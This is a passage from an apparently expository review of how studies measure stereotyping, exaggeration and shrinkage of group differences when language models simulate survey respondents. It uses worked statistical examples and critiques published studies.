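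A positive gamma also doesn't show that a model uses the representativeness heuristic, because any cause of exaggeration would produce one. Jeoung and colleagues offer more specific evidence from two questions. On liberal and conservative views, the most common Republican answer was also the most distinctive. On defence spending, the most common Republican answer was 4 but the most distinctive was 6. If models use the heuristic, their estimates should be pushed up more on defence, as they were in all four models compared. GPT-3.5's estimates for Republicans were 2.01 points too high on defence spending and 0.89 too high on liberal and conservative views. These results are consistent with the heuristic, but two questions are too few to confirm that models use it.

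They also tried three prompts to reduce stereotyping. One explained the heuristic before asking the question, one asked the model for reasons, and one showed the model its first answer and asked for a revised one. They scored these prompts with another number, kappa, which uses the answer that most distinguishes Republicans from Democrats in the model's replies. Kappa is that answer's share in the replies about Republicans, divided by its share in the replies about Democrats, and then by the share of real Republicans who chose it. With these prompts, GPT-4's average kappa fell from 115 to between 25 and 33.

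The drop in GPT-4's kappa is weak evidence that the prompts work, because it may come from a difference in the number of runs. Jeoung and colleagues added one to every count to avoid dividing by zero. If a model gives an answer about Republicans in all 20 runs and never about Democrats, the ratio is 21. With only five runs, the same behaviour gives a ratio of 6. On five of the ten questions, GPT-4's kappa fell by a factor of exactly 21/6, or 3.5, when it had to give reasons. The same drop would occur if the researchers had run the original prompt 20 times and the new one five times, and GPT-4's answers had not changed. For Qwen2.5-72b, none of the three prompts changed the average kappa much. A fairer test would run every prompt equally often and compare the gaps between the parties.

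### When a label seems to decide the answer

Gamma and the slope use only group averages. *When Synthetic Users Fail*, published in July 2026, also accounts for how much members of the same group differ from each other, by measuring how well a person's group predicts that person's answer. The statistic is eta-squared (η²), the share of all variation in answers that lies between groups. It is 0 if all groups have the same average and 1 if the groups differ but everyone within a group gives the same answer. The stereotyping index is the model's eta-squared minus that of real people. If it is positive, the model over-determines answers, which means that group membership predicts the model's answers better than it predicts real people's.

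The study used 10 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers the United States, and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each prompt described a real respondent by attributes such as age, sex, education and, for Americans, political views. The model either predicted that person's answer or gave a probability for each possible answer.

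The largest errors concerned politics. Political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent of the variation in the models' answers. For attitudes to gender roles, they explained about 10 percent among real Americans and 60 to 69 percent in the models' answers. A second statistic, which doesn't treat the answer options as numbers, also showed over-determination.

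The typical error was much smaller. With single answers, the median index ranged from 0.03 to 0.08 on the American survey and from 0.03 to 0.14 on the international one. Some of this error probably comes from sample size, because eta-squared is too high in small samples. The researchers calculated people's eta-squared from the full surveys but the models' from about 100 respondents per question. If answers are unrelated to group membership, the expected eta-squared is the number of groups minus one, divided by the number of respondents minus one. For seven political groups and 100 respondents, this is 6/99, or about 0.06. Chance could therefore explain much of a typical index on the American survey, but not a jump from 1.5 to 67 percent.

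The study also compared the models with a demographic lookup table built from half of the real respondents. For each person in the other half, the table predicts the most common answer among people in the first half with the same characteristics, such as education, race, sex and political views. If too few people match, it uses a broader group.

| Correct predictions | American survey | International survey |
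|---|---|---|
| Demographic lookup | 58.9% | 38.8% |
| Best model, single answer | 58.7% | 24.9% |
| Best model, most likely option in its distribution | 58.9% | 27.7% |

No language model beat the lookup. On the American survey, the best ones tied with it, but a simple statistical model using the same personal details reached about 62 percent. On the international survey, all four language models did 11 to 22 percentage points worse than the lookup. That survey often used ten-point scales, but giving credit for near misses didn't change the result. A researcher who already has survey data for a question gains nothing from asking these models to guess individual answers.

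The researchers considered how such errors might affect a company or campaign that uses simulated people to find the group most likely to hold some attitude. Sonnet's median gap between the highest and lowest groups was 2.3 times the real one on the American survey and 2.5 times on the international one. It picked the wrong group as highest in 50 percent of cases on the American survey and 72 percent on the international one. In 28 percent of all cases on the international survey, the real gap was 10 points or less but Sonnet's was at least 25. On a question about whether the government or people themselves should be responsible for providing for everyone, real answers differed by less than 5 points between education levels, while Sonnet's differed by 74.

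The small sample also affects these results, because 100 respondents in seven groups is only about 14 people per group. If the model's answers varied as much as real people's, the highest and lowest groups would typically differ by about 35 points by chance alone. It is also easy to pick the wrong group as highest when several real groups are nearly tied, though the mistake then matters little. The 74-point gap is too large to be due to chance, but the rates of wrong choices and false gaps need confirmation with larger samples.

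### How a model can flatten and exaggerate at once

*When Synthetic Users Fail* presents its results as the opposite of the worry that models flatten groups. However, a high eta-squared can come either from large gaps between groups or from little variety within them. The five invented groups show the difference. Their true averages have a variance of 0.208 and the variance within each group is 1, so eta-squared is 0.208/1.208, or 0.17. The table shows what happens with different amounts of variety within the groups:

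| | Slope | Standard deviation within groups | Eta-squared | Stereotyping index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Model 1 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Model 1, with little variety | 0.31 | 0.1 | 0.67 | +0.49 |
| Model 2 | −0.69 | 1 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.45 | +0.28 |

Model 1 has by far the highest index, although the differences between its groups are less than a third of their true size. Members of each group are so alike that a person's group still largely determines the answer. Model 2 has a perfect index even though it has the order of the groups mostly backwards, because eta-squared ignores which groups are higher.

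One formula covers all these cases. Let *k* be the standard deviation of the model's group averages divided by that of the true averages, and let *w* be the model's standard deviation within groups divided by the true one. Then η²/(1 − η²) is (*k*/*w*)² times as large for the model as for real people, and the index is positive whenever *k* is greater than *w*. A model with a *k* of 0.5 and a *w* of 0.25 both flattens and over-determines, because it halves the differences between groups but reduces the spread within them by three quarters.

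For the banks, *k*/*w* would have to be about 12 to raise eta-squared from 1.5 to 67 percent. Enlarging the differences by Sonnet's median factor of 2.3 would raise it only to about 7 percent. A model would need to show much larger differences between the political groups, much less variety within each group, or both.

A standard deviation of 0.1 is possible only if the model may answer with decimals. When it has to choose one option, less variety in its answers often also widens the gaps between groups. Suppose 60 percent of liberals and 40 percent of conservatives support a policy. A model guesses most accurately by always choosing each group's most common answer, but this widens the gap from 20 points to 100 and raises eta-squared from 0.04 to 1.

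The prompt for single answers instructed the model to predict how a specific person would answer, which calls for this kind of guess. The demographic lookup makes such guesses too, and would also get a very high eta-squared for the groups in its table. Such a guess therefore improves the model's score in the study's accuracy test but counts as stereotyping in the study's index. A high index from single answers doesn't show that the model would exaggerate group averages if a researcher asked for them.

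Asking for a whole distribution should avoid this problem, since the model can estimate that 60 percent of liberals would support the policy. The median index for Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.051 to 0.031 on the American survey and from 0.136 to 0.054 on the international one. Sonnet's rose from 0.081 to 0.104 on the American survey and hardly changed on the international one, from 0.107 to 0.103. The medians don't always cover the same questions and groups, so small changes mean little. Llama 3.1 8B often failed to give a usable distribution, as did Haiku on the international survey, so those results are unreliable.

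Sonnet's result on the American survey is the best evidence that some exaggeration is real. With the distribution prompt, its combined answers for all groups closely matched the real distribution, so their total variation was about right. Eta-squared could then be too high only if the differences between groups were too large. This assumes that the researchers calculated variation from the whole distributions, which the paper does not say explicitly. If they reduced each distribution to its average or most likely option, the variation within groups would have shrunk again.

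### Why other studies find differences that are too small

The strongest evidence that models underestimate group differences comes from *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026). The researchers used two American surveys, a Pew survey about economic inequality and an international survey programme's questions about national identity. They gave eleven open models a respondent's demographic profile and eight of that person's other answers, then measured the probability each model assigned to each option for a further question. Across about 2,500 group differences that were clear in the real data and at least 5 points wide, the typical difference in the median model was only about a fifth of its real size.

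Some shortfall was inevitable, because choosing differences that look large in a survey favours those that chance has enlarged. But a standard statistical model, given the same information as the language models and trained on other respondents' answers, recovered 74 percent of the typical difference on one survey and 55 percent on the other. The language models therefore missed much that was predictable from the data.

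The two studies disagree partly because they included different gaps between groups. Suppose the real gap between two groups is 2 points on one question and 20 on another, and a model gives 11 for both. It makes the small gap more than five times as large and nearly halves the large one, although its average gap is exactly right. Wang and colleagues left out real gaps below 5 points, so their ratio could not count the false divisions that *When Synthetic Users Fail* reports. The July study included these small gaps, which easily produce huge multiples, as also happens with gamma on women's rights.

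Studies also differ in how they get answers from the model. Wang and colleagues kept the model's full probabilities, and they warn that drawing one answer per person can make an attitude that is common in a group look nearly unanimous. Da Silva and colleagues found differences that were too small in 43 of 52 combinations of model, question and method. They report that the result depends partly on whether researchers read token probabilities or have the model choose an answer.

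How well models reproduce group differences also depends on the subject of the question. Wang and colleagues separated questions about people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, from questions about their attitudes. The median model reproduced 76 percent of the clear differences in circumstances but only 22 percent of those in attitudes. It also exaggerated some income differences. Americans earning at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. When the researchers gave the models randomly reassigned profiles, the gap between the same two income labels was 51 points.

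Differences in attitudes between religious groups had a median ratio of zero, and the models reversed some of them. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing adequate retirement income, but seven of the eleven models had atheists as the more likely group. In da Silva and colleagues' study, every model underestimated the differences between groups in happiness and left-right position. Models exaggerated differences only in religious attendance and trust in other people.

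By contrast, models given party labels have exaggerated group differences under several methods. Jeoung and colleagues asked models to place the parties. Tonin and colleagues had models choose people's friends, and two Llama models and Qwen2.5 72B chose too many Democratic friends for Democratic voters and too few for Republican voters. People also exaggerate party differences, and models may have learned to do so from their writing. No study has yet run both kinds of test on the same models with the same groups and questions, which would be the best way to separate these explanations.

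Differences between the models probably explain less. In the study by Wang and colleagues, larger models reproduced 6 to 18 percentage points more of the clear differences in the Pew survey than smaller models from the same family. In the July study, Sonnet had a higher stereotyping index than the smaller Haiku. Both results would make sense if larger models respond more strongly to a group label. A stronger response would improve accuracy where a smaller model shows too little difference, but reduce it where the real difference is slight.

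Wang and colleagues also tested whether models rely on a person's group label or on the person's earlier answers. They gave the models each respondent's earlier answers together with a stranger's profile. The median model reproduced 36 percent of the clear differences in the Pew survey when the researchers grouped its predictions by the profile in the prompt, but only 12 percent when they grouped them by the respondents' real characteristics. A model can therefore rely heavily on a label and still make the differences between groups too small.

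### Which measures to report together

No single number separates these errors, but four measures cover most cases:

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Slope, with the correlation | Differences between groups that are too large or too small overall | Variety within groups |
| Believed and true gap for each pair of groups, in points | False, missing and reversed differences | Variety within groups |
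| Standard deviation ratio within groups | Members who are too alike or too different | Differences between groups |
| Eta-squared for the model and for people | Group membership that predicts answers too well or too poorly | The order of the groups, and whether gaps or variety caused the error |

The pairs should include groups that hardly differ in reality, because a model's descriptions can show a difference that doesn't exist. For those pairs, the gap is better reported in points than as a multiple, because dividing by a real gap near zero gives enormous numbers. With only two groups, the gap in points should also replace gamma, unless the results will be compared with earlier studies.

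Eta-squared needs a correction when the sample is small. With *N* respondents and *G* groups, the usual corrected value is 1 − (1 − η²)(*N* − 1)/(*N* − *G*). For 100 respondents and seven groups, this reduces a value of 0.06 to about zero. Correcting both the human and the model values makes them comparable even if one sample is much larger.

All four measures should come from the same prompt and, if possible, from whole distributions. If the researcher also collects single answers, and the gap between groups is too large in those but correct in the stated distributions, this suggests that the error comes from how the model chooses an answer rather than from an exaggerated belief about the groups.

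## Telling systematic bias from ordinary error

Suppose a model underrates how much the average Moroccan cares about morality. It may be biased against Moroccans, or it may underrate every country whose people give high ratings. A list of errors isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Researchers also often mean different things when they call a model biased.

### Three meanings of bias

Most fairness tests count any association between a group and a trait as bias. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) had eight models choose one of two group labels for each word in a list. GPT-4 put "girl" next to seven school subjects, five of them in the arts and humanities, and "boy" next to seven others, five of them in science, engineering and mathematics. On another list, it put "white" next to all eight pleasant words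 and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones. Bai and colleagues compared the models' scores with zero, meaning no association, and found bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes. Yet GPT-4 had passed the usual direct tests. For example, it correctly chose "not enough info" on 98 percent of ambiguous questions about social groups.

This kind of association test doesn't measure accuracy. If more boys than girls study engineering, a model with perfect figures would still pair "boy" with "engineering" when it has to choose. When a model pairs a race with "wonderful" or "awful", there is no true figure to compare against, because a preference for one race is an attitude, not a description. Association tests are well suited to measuring attitudes, and *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* notes that most research on models' stereotypes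 has measured such general positive or negative associations.

In statistics, bias is error in a consistent direction, as when a bathroom scale always shows two kilos too much. Judd and Park's "valence inaccuracy" is narrower and covers only errors that make some groups look better or worse than they are.

One belief can be biased in one of these senses and not in another. Suppose 40 percent of group P and 30 percent of group Q do volunteer work, and a model gives one of these pairs of estimates under every wording:

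| Estimate for P | Estimate for Q | Associates a group with volunteering? | Consistently wrong? | Errors favour a group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | Yes | No | No |
| 35% | 35% | No | Yes | Yes, Q |
| 50% | 40% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 45% | 25% | Yes | Yes | Yes, P |

A fairness test would fail the first pair, which is exactly right, and pass the second, which rates P too low and Q too high. One attribute is not enough to establish valence inaccuracy, since the model might make the opposite mistake about honesty or thrift.

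Psychologists also speak of cognitive biases. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) measured these by changing how a decision was framed and checking whether the model's answer changed. From here on, "bias" means a consistent departure from the truth, and "favouritism" means errors that flatter some groups at others' expense.

### Splitting an error into its parts

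A consistent error survives rewording, while an ordinary one changes size and often direction. The mean squared error splits over several wordings of a question as it does over several groups, into the square of the average error plus the variance. In this invented case, 40 percent of adults in both countries belong to a sports club:

| | Answers to five wordings | Average error | Mean squared error | Squared average error | Variance |
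|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peruvians | 48, 52, 44, 50, 46 | +8 | 72.0 | 64 | 8.0 |
| Kenyans | 28, 52, 33, 49, 43 | +1 | 85.4 | 1 | 84.4 |

The model does slightly worse on Kenyans by mean squared error, but it has no settled belief about them. It consistently overestimates Peruvians.

Part of the 64 may still be chance. If the survey had 100 respondents per country, the standard error of a 40 percent share is 4.9 points, which adds about 24 to the expected squared error. Estimating the model's average answer from only five wordings adds about 2 more (the sample variance of 10, divided by 5). Subtracting both leaves 38. So roughly 38 of the total 72 is consistent error, 24 is survey noise and 10 comes from the wording. For Kenyans the same subtraction gives a negative number, so there is no sign of bias.

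These shares are right only on average over many groups. For Peruvians alone, the average error of 8 has a standard error of about 5, so even this apparently clear case could be due to chance. The subtraction also doesn't remove a consistent fault in the survey, such as a sample with too many athletic young people, which would stay in the 38 and look like the model's bias.

Much of the error in predicting individuals is unavoidable. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, had models predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models' average error ranged from 1.57 to 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for ordinary regression. A fair estimate of how much the best model could have improved is therefore about 0.2 points, rather than 1.57. Asking a model to estimate its own error can't replace this comparison,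 because *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026) found that such estimates are poorly calibrated.

### When errors form a pattern

An error about one group is weak evidence of systematic bias, so researchers look for a pattern across prompts, models, groups and attributes. The easiest check is whether the error stays in the same direction when the prompt is reworded. If each of ten wordings were equally likely to produce an overestimate or an underestimate, all ten would err in the same direction only once in 512 tries. Some published findings fail this check. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' moral choices could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", and concluded that earlier claims about these judgements do not hold.

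Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between wordings might suggest, because models that learned from much the same web pages are not independent. If five such models all overrate Canadians, the error probably doesn't come from one company's training methods, but all five could have learned it from the same source.

Errors may also grow with a group's distance from the societies that dominate the training text. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a multilingual model's moral judgements with two large international surveys and found the closest match for WEIRD countries. But distance often correlates with other factors. In Eriksson and colleagues' data, for example, most or all of the models' better performance on developed societies disappeared after adjusting for other features of those societies' norms.

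To detect favouritism, the researcher needs both flattering and unflattering attributes. A model that favours Germans over Laotians would put Laotians too low on honesty and too high on cheating, while a model that gives lower numbers for Laotians on everything would put them too low on both. The large moral values study, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, doesn't allow this comparison because its questionnaire measures only moral concerns, which are all meant to be good. Whether they are good is partly a matter of taste. For example, one statement used to measure Purity expresses admiration for people who remain virgins until marriage, and some readers would not take a low score as an insult.

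### Whether the moral values study found favouritism

The GPT models in the study overrated moral concern in some Western countries and underrated it in several others. Zewail, the lead author, told UMass Amherst that models portray less WEIRD nations as "less morally concerned than they actually are". That describes the errors correctly, but it doesn't establish that the models treat these nations differently from Western ones.

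Model 1 shrinks the differences between the five invented groups (its slope is 0.31). It underrates high scorers, and it overrates low scorers or gets them nearly right. Suppose that A and B, the two lowest-scoring groups, are Western and the others are not. Model 1's average error is then +0.05 for the Western groups and −0.53 for the rest. This would look like strong favouritism, but the model would make nearly the same errors if the labels were swapped, because the errors depend mainly on how high each group scores.

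A researcher can separate the two explanations by fitting this equation to all the groups:

error = *a* + (*b* − 1) × true score + *c* × *W*

Here *W* is 1 for Western groups and 0 for others, *b* is the slope and *c* is the favouritism that remains between groups with the same true score. For Model 1, *b* is still 0.31, but *c* is only 0.03, so the apparent favouritism of 0.58 almost vanishes.

The same thing could have happened in the real study, because the countries that the models underrated tend to score high. According to the UK World Values Survey's *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, people in WEIRD nations endorse Purity and Loyalty least, and both matter much more in countries such as Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Morocco. Published averages for 19 countries on the same questionnaire show a similar pattern. On a scale from 1 to 5, averaged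 over all six values, Egypt scores 4.18, Morocco 3.97 and Nigeria 3.91, while Ireland scores 3.33 and New Zealand 3.22.

The study's follow-up tests, which use local languages, other companies' models and a second theory of morality, would rule out several possible causes, but not a tendency to shrink differences between countries. If the same countries still give high ratings, a model with that tendency will still underrate them. Dolan's account doesn't mention any adjustment for countries' true scores.

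*Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* used the 19-country averages as its human baseline and had six open models answer as people from each country. The table compares some of its results with the countries' true scores. The paper calls the model figures mean absolute differences, but some are too large for that on a five-point scale, so they are probably distances over the six values combined:

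| Country | Human average | Llama 3.3 70B's error | Mistral 7B's error | Qwen2.5 7B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4.18 | 1.26 | 4.79 | 1.42 |
| Morocco | 3.97 | 1.46 | 4.20 | 1.14 |
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 1.19 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| South Africa | 3.75 | 1.45 | 3.24 | 0.38 |
| France | 3.71 | 1.51 | 3.74 | 0.72 |
| Ireland | 3.33 | 2.53 | 3.32 | 0.66 |
| New Zealand | 3.22 | 2.49 | 2.00 | 0.93 |
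| Japan | 2.73 | 4.34 | 1.71 | 1.92 |

The most likely explanation is that Llama gives high ratings for nearly everyone, Mistral gives low ones, and Qwen stays in the middle and misses both the high and low ends. Someone who had only the Mistral figures might instead conclude that the model is biased against Egyptians, or, with only the Llama figures, that it has a problem with the Japanese. Across all 19 countries, Mistral 7B's error correlates .85 with the human average. In four of the other models, the correlation is between −.87 and −.97, and it stays below −.75 when Japan is excluded.

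The average error over all six models is 1.57 for the five European countries and 1.42 for the five African ones, although the paper concludes that models represent Western countries better. Comparing countries with nearly equal true scores is fairer. France, Russia, Kenya and South Africa all have true averages between 3.71 and 3.75, and the models' average errors for them are 1.39, 1.64, 1.54 and 1.24, which shows no Western advantage. These are persona answers from older open models, so they don't show what GPT-4o would do when asked for estimates, but they do show how easily true scores can produce apparent bias.

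Press freedom is a useful contrast because Western countries score high on it. Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025) had six models rate press freedom in 180 countries and compared the ratings with an expert index. Each model rated between 71 and 93 percent of countries as less free than the experts did, and the underestimates were largest where the press is freest. This pattern would be expected from models that understate differences between countries and also rate countries too low overall, though Loaiza and colleagues call it paradoxical. A general bias in favor of the West should have raised Western scores for press freedom as well as morality, but on both measures the models underestimated countries with high scores.

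Five of the six models also rated their home country's press more favourably than expected from their general pessimism. This could be real favouritism, but only if the expected rating accounts for how free that country's press is. Shrinkage alone would make a country with a middling score look favoured.

The preprint of *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* reports that the models overestimated Care and underestimated Purity in general. Shrinking the differences between countries can't cause an error in the same direction nearly everywhere, because it moves high and low scorers towards each other and leaves the average where it was. The direction of the error would also fit a model that applied a Western pattern of values to everyone. In the 19-country data, New Zealanders rate Care 1.26 points above Purity and the Irish 1.50 points, but for Egyptians the gap is only 0.19.

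The study gives good evidence that the models are biased about which values people hold, but not that they favour Western countries in overall moral concern. Running the regression on the 48 countries would help separate such favouritism from a tendency to shrink differences between countries, especially if it included non-Western places that score low, such as Japan. A model that shrinks differences should overrate the Japanese, while one that favours the West should underrate them.

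Sampling error can look like shrinkage in the regression. If a country's sample happens to score too high, the same chance error raises its "true" score and makes the model's estimate look too low. Researchers can avoid this by splitting the respondents in two and taking the true score from one half and the model's error from the other. With small samples, they should also correct for the unreliability of the true scores, or the control will be incomplete.

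### Errors that favour different groups on different questions

In *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) present the main rival to the view that models consistently favour some groups. They agree with critics that models can't replace survey respondents, but think the critics are probably wrong about why. They found that a model's answers on any one topic are strongly biased and vary little, but the direction of the bias changes at random from one topic to the next, a pattern they call "machine bias".

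Their experiment supplied the four survey questions and the small groups that da Silva and colleagues later used. On happiness, the median difference between two groups was 0.115 in the survey but only 0.033 in the answers of Mixtral, one of the models. When a model gives almost everyone the same answer, its error about a group depends mostly on how far the group's survey answer is from that one. Da Silva and colleagues say this explains most of the errors in the original study.

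A model might estimate that about 30 percent of people trust others, whatever group it is asked about. If the real figure is 32 percent for retired Mexicans and 55 percent for Australian students, the model will seem to understand the retirees and misjudge the students. On another question, its default answer may be closer to the students' real answer, and it will seem to favour them instead. This can happen even if the same amount has been written about both groups.

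For Boelaert and colleagues, however, a model "favours" the group whose answers it comes closest to, and attending church or leaning left is not clearly flattering. Machine bias therefore directly challenges the claim that models represent the same groups best on every topic, but only indirectly challenges claims of valence inaccuracy.

Testing either claim requires many topics. For valence, the researcher should score every attribute so that higher is more flattering, subtract each attribute's average error across all groups, and then average the remaining errors for each group. This corresponds to Cronbach's "differential elevation". As more attributes are added, a group's average stays away from zero under favouritism but drifts towards zero under machine bias.

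If a group's relative error has a standard deviation of 6 points across topics, its average has a standard error of 3 points with four topics and 1 point with 36. Four topics are therefore too few to show that the direction of the bias is random, and a researcher using only four could easily miss a modest but consistent bias.

Both views may also be partly right, because their evidence covers different groups. Atari and colleagues' finding about cultural distance concerns whole countries, whereas Boelaert and colleagues also divided people by age, sex, education and employment. A model could be biased towards Western countries and still make haphazard errors about retired, unemployed or young people.

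### Differences that do not exist

Favouritism and machine bias both concern groups that really differ. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, looked at groups that hardly differ at all. They showed people inkblots and abstract paintings, and asked for three objects, three abstract concepts and one feeling that each image brought to mind. One sample of 300 people gave their own impressions. Five further samples of 300 predicted the impressions of two groups each:

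- Republicans and Democrats
- men and women
- extroverts and introverts
- city people and country people
- morning people and night people

GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B did both tasks, playing a member of each group in the first. Zhao and colleagues then gave each set of words to the same two models and had them guess which of the two groups it came from. If the groups' words don't differ, the guesses will be right about half the time. These are the averages over the five pairs, with a range where the two guessing models disagreed:

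| Who answered | Correct guesses from own impressions | Correct guesses from predictions about groups |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50–53% | 68–74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 86–94% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 65–69% | 84–90% |

Republicans and Democrats see much the same things in an inkblot. People expect the two groups to differ moderately, but the models separated them almost perfectly. Zhao and colleagues conclude that people show "stereotype exaggeration", enlarging weak but real tendencies, while models show "stereotype hallucination", producing differences that have no basis in what the two groups see.

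Models and people clearly differ in degree, but it is less certain that they differ in kind. If guesses from people's own impressions are right only 50 to 53 percent of the time, there is almost no real difference for people to exaggerate. Zhao and colleagues also mapped the meanings of the words and found that people's predictions stayed closer in subject to their own impressions than the models' predictions did to theirs. That doesn't show that people are right about the direction in which Republicans and Democrats differ. A direct test would take each word that people expected more from one group and check whether that group used it more.

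Two features of the experiment also made separation more likely. The instructions for predictions falsely stated that research had found significant differences between the groups, which could lead a model that follows instructions to predict differences. And one model answering the same prompt 80 times will produce less varied predictions than 300 different people. When predictions vary little within each group, even small differences between groups make them easy to tell apart and raise eta-squared.

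Zhao and colleagues tried to answer the second objection by giving GPT-4o mini each participant's real answers to three images and having it predict the fourth. Its answers were still too alike. They describe this as evidence that hallucination persists after fine-tuning, but they put the participants' answers in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model on them. The test also covered only individual impressions, where the model correctly showed little difference between groups, so they did not test whether real data would remove the group differences it invents.

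Even so, the result fits false gaps such as the one between education levels in *When Synthetic Users Fail*. Shrinkage can't cause these errors, because there is no real gap to shrink. They may not be favouritism either. A model that expects introverts to see "solitude" and extroverts to see "celebration" is wrong about both groups without clearly favouring either.

### Where the errors come from

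The training text may contain too little about a group, or too much of it may come from outsiders. Safety training, the later stage in which developers discourage offensive answers, may change the estimates too. Each cause should leave different traces:

| Cause | Likely errors | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little text | Answers that change with the wording or stay near a general average | The error shrinks when the prompt includes reliable articles about the group |
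| Text by outsiders | Stable errors that match outsiders' mistakes | The model's estimates are closer to foreigners' estimates than to residents' |
| Safety training | Refusals, or differences that are too small on sensitive subjects only | The error is absent from the same model before this training |
| A poor prompt | Errors that depend on the form of the question | The error disappears when the researcher asks for percentages |

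A researcher should rule out the last cause first because it is the easiest to test. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* reports that asking models for standard deviations and the proportion of people giving each response captured the full range of people's answers better than common prompts did. Making the scenarios clearer to human readers also improved the match. An error that disappears after such changes is weak evidence about the training text.

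Shrinkage is a natural result of too little text, and it isn't always a fault. Someone who knows nothing about Moroccan morals should guess the average for all countries, even though that guess will be too low if Moroccans score high. Cronbach's algebra shows that the less a judge knows, the closer together the judge's estimates should be. Guessing the average would be harder to excuse for a well-documented group.

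If the error in the moral values study came only from English text by foreigners, we would expect prompts in local languages to remove it, but they did not. This is weak evidence against outsiders' text as the cause, because a model can answer in Urdu with information from English sources, and shrinkage would persist across languages. Surveying outsiders would be much more informative. If Americans underestimate Moroccans' concern with Purity by half a point, and GPT makes a similar error for Morocco and twenty other countries, the model has probably learned the outsiders' view.

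*Made-in China, Thinking in America* found a Western skew in Chinese models too. If Western companies and their reviewers were mainly responsible for the skew, models from elsewhere should err differently, so this result suggests that the source is training text shared by Chinese and American developers. However, the paper tested the models' own values, not their estimates of other people's values.

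Safety training seems to change a model's direct answers more than its word associations. All the models Bai and colleagues tested had been through safety training, and GPT-4 passed the direct tests while still linking "black" with unpleasant words. The models also linked gay people with positive words, and safety training might explain this reversal of the usual prejudice. Confirming the effect of training would require comparing the same models before and after it. For tests of accuracy, the comparison should use the same direct questions at both stages and check whether errors vary with the true score as well as with the group, since training that makes a model's answers more cautious could shrink every difference without favouring any group.

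## Using accurate and inaccurate group beliefs to judge individuals

A belief can be accurate about a group and still lead to an unfair decision about one of its members. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a Los Angeles pension plan that required women to contribute more than men because women live longer on average. The averages were correct, but many women die younger than the average man.

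People often confuse whether a belief about a group is accurate with whether it is accurate about each member. Jussim and colleagues argue that an exception doesn't refute an average, in reply to some critics who call stereotypes inaccurate because a group's average can't describe every member. For example, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson has a doctorate, but this is no evidence against the belief that relatively few African Americans complete college. Testing that belief requires the group's graduation rate.

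The critics have a stronger argument when they say that harm comes from applying group averages to individuals. Jussim and colleagues answer that researchers have to test whether people do this indiscriminately. That testing is necessary, but it can't show how much weight a group average deserves when judging an individual.

### How much the group should count

Suppose 60 percent of applicants from group P and 40 percent of those from group Q could do a certain job well. An employer can use Bayes' rule to estimate one applicant's chances by multiplying the odds before seeing any evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the evidence is among capable applicants as among the rest. An applicant from Q starts with odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. If a good test result is ten times as common among capable applicants as among the rest, it raises the odds to 6.7, a probability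 of 87 percent.

| Evidence about the applicant | Likelihood ratio | Probability for P | Probability for Q | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| Good reference | 3 | 82% | 67% | 15 |
| Good test result | 10 | 94% | 87% | 7 |
| Successful trial month | 50 | 99% | 97% | 2 |

An employer who has no evidence about individual applicants and hires only from group P turns away every applicant from group Q, although 40 percent of them could do the job. After an applicant completes a successful trial month, knowing their group hardly changes the estimate of whether they can do the job. This assumes that the evidence is equally informative for both groups, which may not be true of a test that some applicants take in their second language.

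For rare attributes, the gap can grow before it shrinks. If the starting figures are 10 and 5 percent, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises them to 53 and 34 percent, so the gap widens from 5 points to 18. A likelihood ratio of about 1,000 is needed to reduce it to 1 point.

Even a tiny gap between two accurate estimates can decide who gets the job. An employer who always picks the applicant with the higher probability will choose the applicant from P over the one from Q whenever the evidence about them is equal, including after the trial month.

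Inaccurate beliefs can lead people to give the group far too much weight when judging an individual. In the invented survey, groups A and E have true averages of 3.0 and 4.2, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Suppose an interview places one member of each group at 3.6, and interview errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the scores within each group and the interview errors are normally distributed, the best estimate for each person is a weighted average of the interview result and the group average. The group average's weight is the error variance divided by the sum of the error variance and the variance within the group, which is 0.25/1.25, or 20 percent. The best estimates are therefore 3.48 for the member of A and 3.72 for the member of E, only 0.24 apart.

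Model 3 puts the two group averages at 2.4 and 4.8. If it also assumes a standard deviation of only 0.5 within each group, the group's weight rises to 50 percent, and the model's estimates for two people with identical interviews are 3.0 and 4.2. This gap of 1.2 points is five times as large as it should be. Exaggerating the difference between the groups doubles the gap, and underestimating the variation within them multiplies it by another 2.5.

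### How much the group counts in practice

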